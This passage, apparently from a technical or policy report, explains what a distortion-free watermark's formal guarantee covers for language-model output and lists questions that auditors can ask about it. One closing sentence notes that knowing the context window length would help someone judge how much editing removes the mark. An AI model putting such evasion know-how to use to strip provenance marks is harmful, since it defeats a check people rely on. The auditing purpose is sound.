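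The precise definition was still valuable because it let researchers work out on paper that repeated prompts could give identical answers, calculate how much ten votes would lose, and design samplers with a stronger guarantee. A general promise of good quality would have been harder to refute or repair. The case therefore supports treating proofs as strong evidence for the exact property they establish, and seeking separate evidence for a product's other claims.

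### Questions to ask about a "provable" claim

A buyer, regulator or auditor can ask the same questions about any tool with a formal guarantee. The right-hand column lists the answers for a distortion-free watermark.

| Question | Answer for a distortion-free watermark |
|---|---|
| What does the theorem hold constant, and what does it average over? | It keeps the model and settings constant and averages over keys. The provider uses one key or a small pool. |
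| How many uses does it cover? | One token, or one response if the software masks repeated windows. Covering a whole request takes separate keys or a shared record of windows. |
| Which parts does the proof idealise? | It treats the keyed numbers as truly random, independent and unlimited in precision. |
| Does the proof describe the program that runs? | Usually only the algorithm. The provider should name the sampling rule, the masking rule, the order of steps and the treatment of drafts. |
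| What experiment could show that the claim is false? | Sending the same prompts many times with the mark on and off, under the keys in use. |
| Which related claims need their own evidence? | Detection rates, resistance to editing and false positives. |
| Who would notice a failure? | Probably not someone who reads one answer. Programs that count votes would be affected first, and their users might see only unusually confident results. |

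Providers can answer most of these questions without making the watermark easy to forge, because forgery should be hard as long as the key stays secret. They can publish how many keys they use, how often they change them, and whether masking covers a response or a whole request. The length of the context window is more sensitive, since it would help someone judge how many words to edit to remove the watermark, but a provider could still disclose it to an auditor in confidence.
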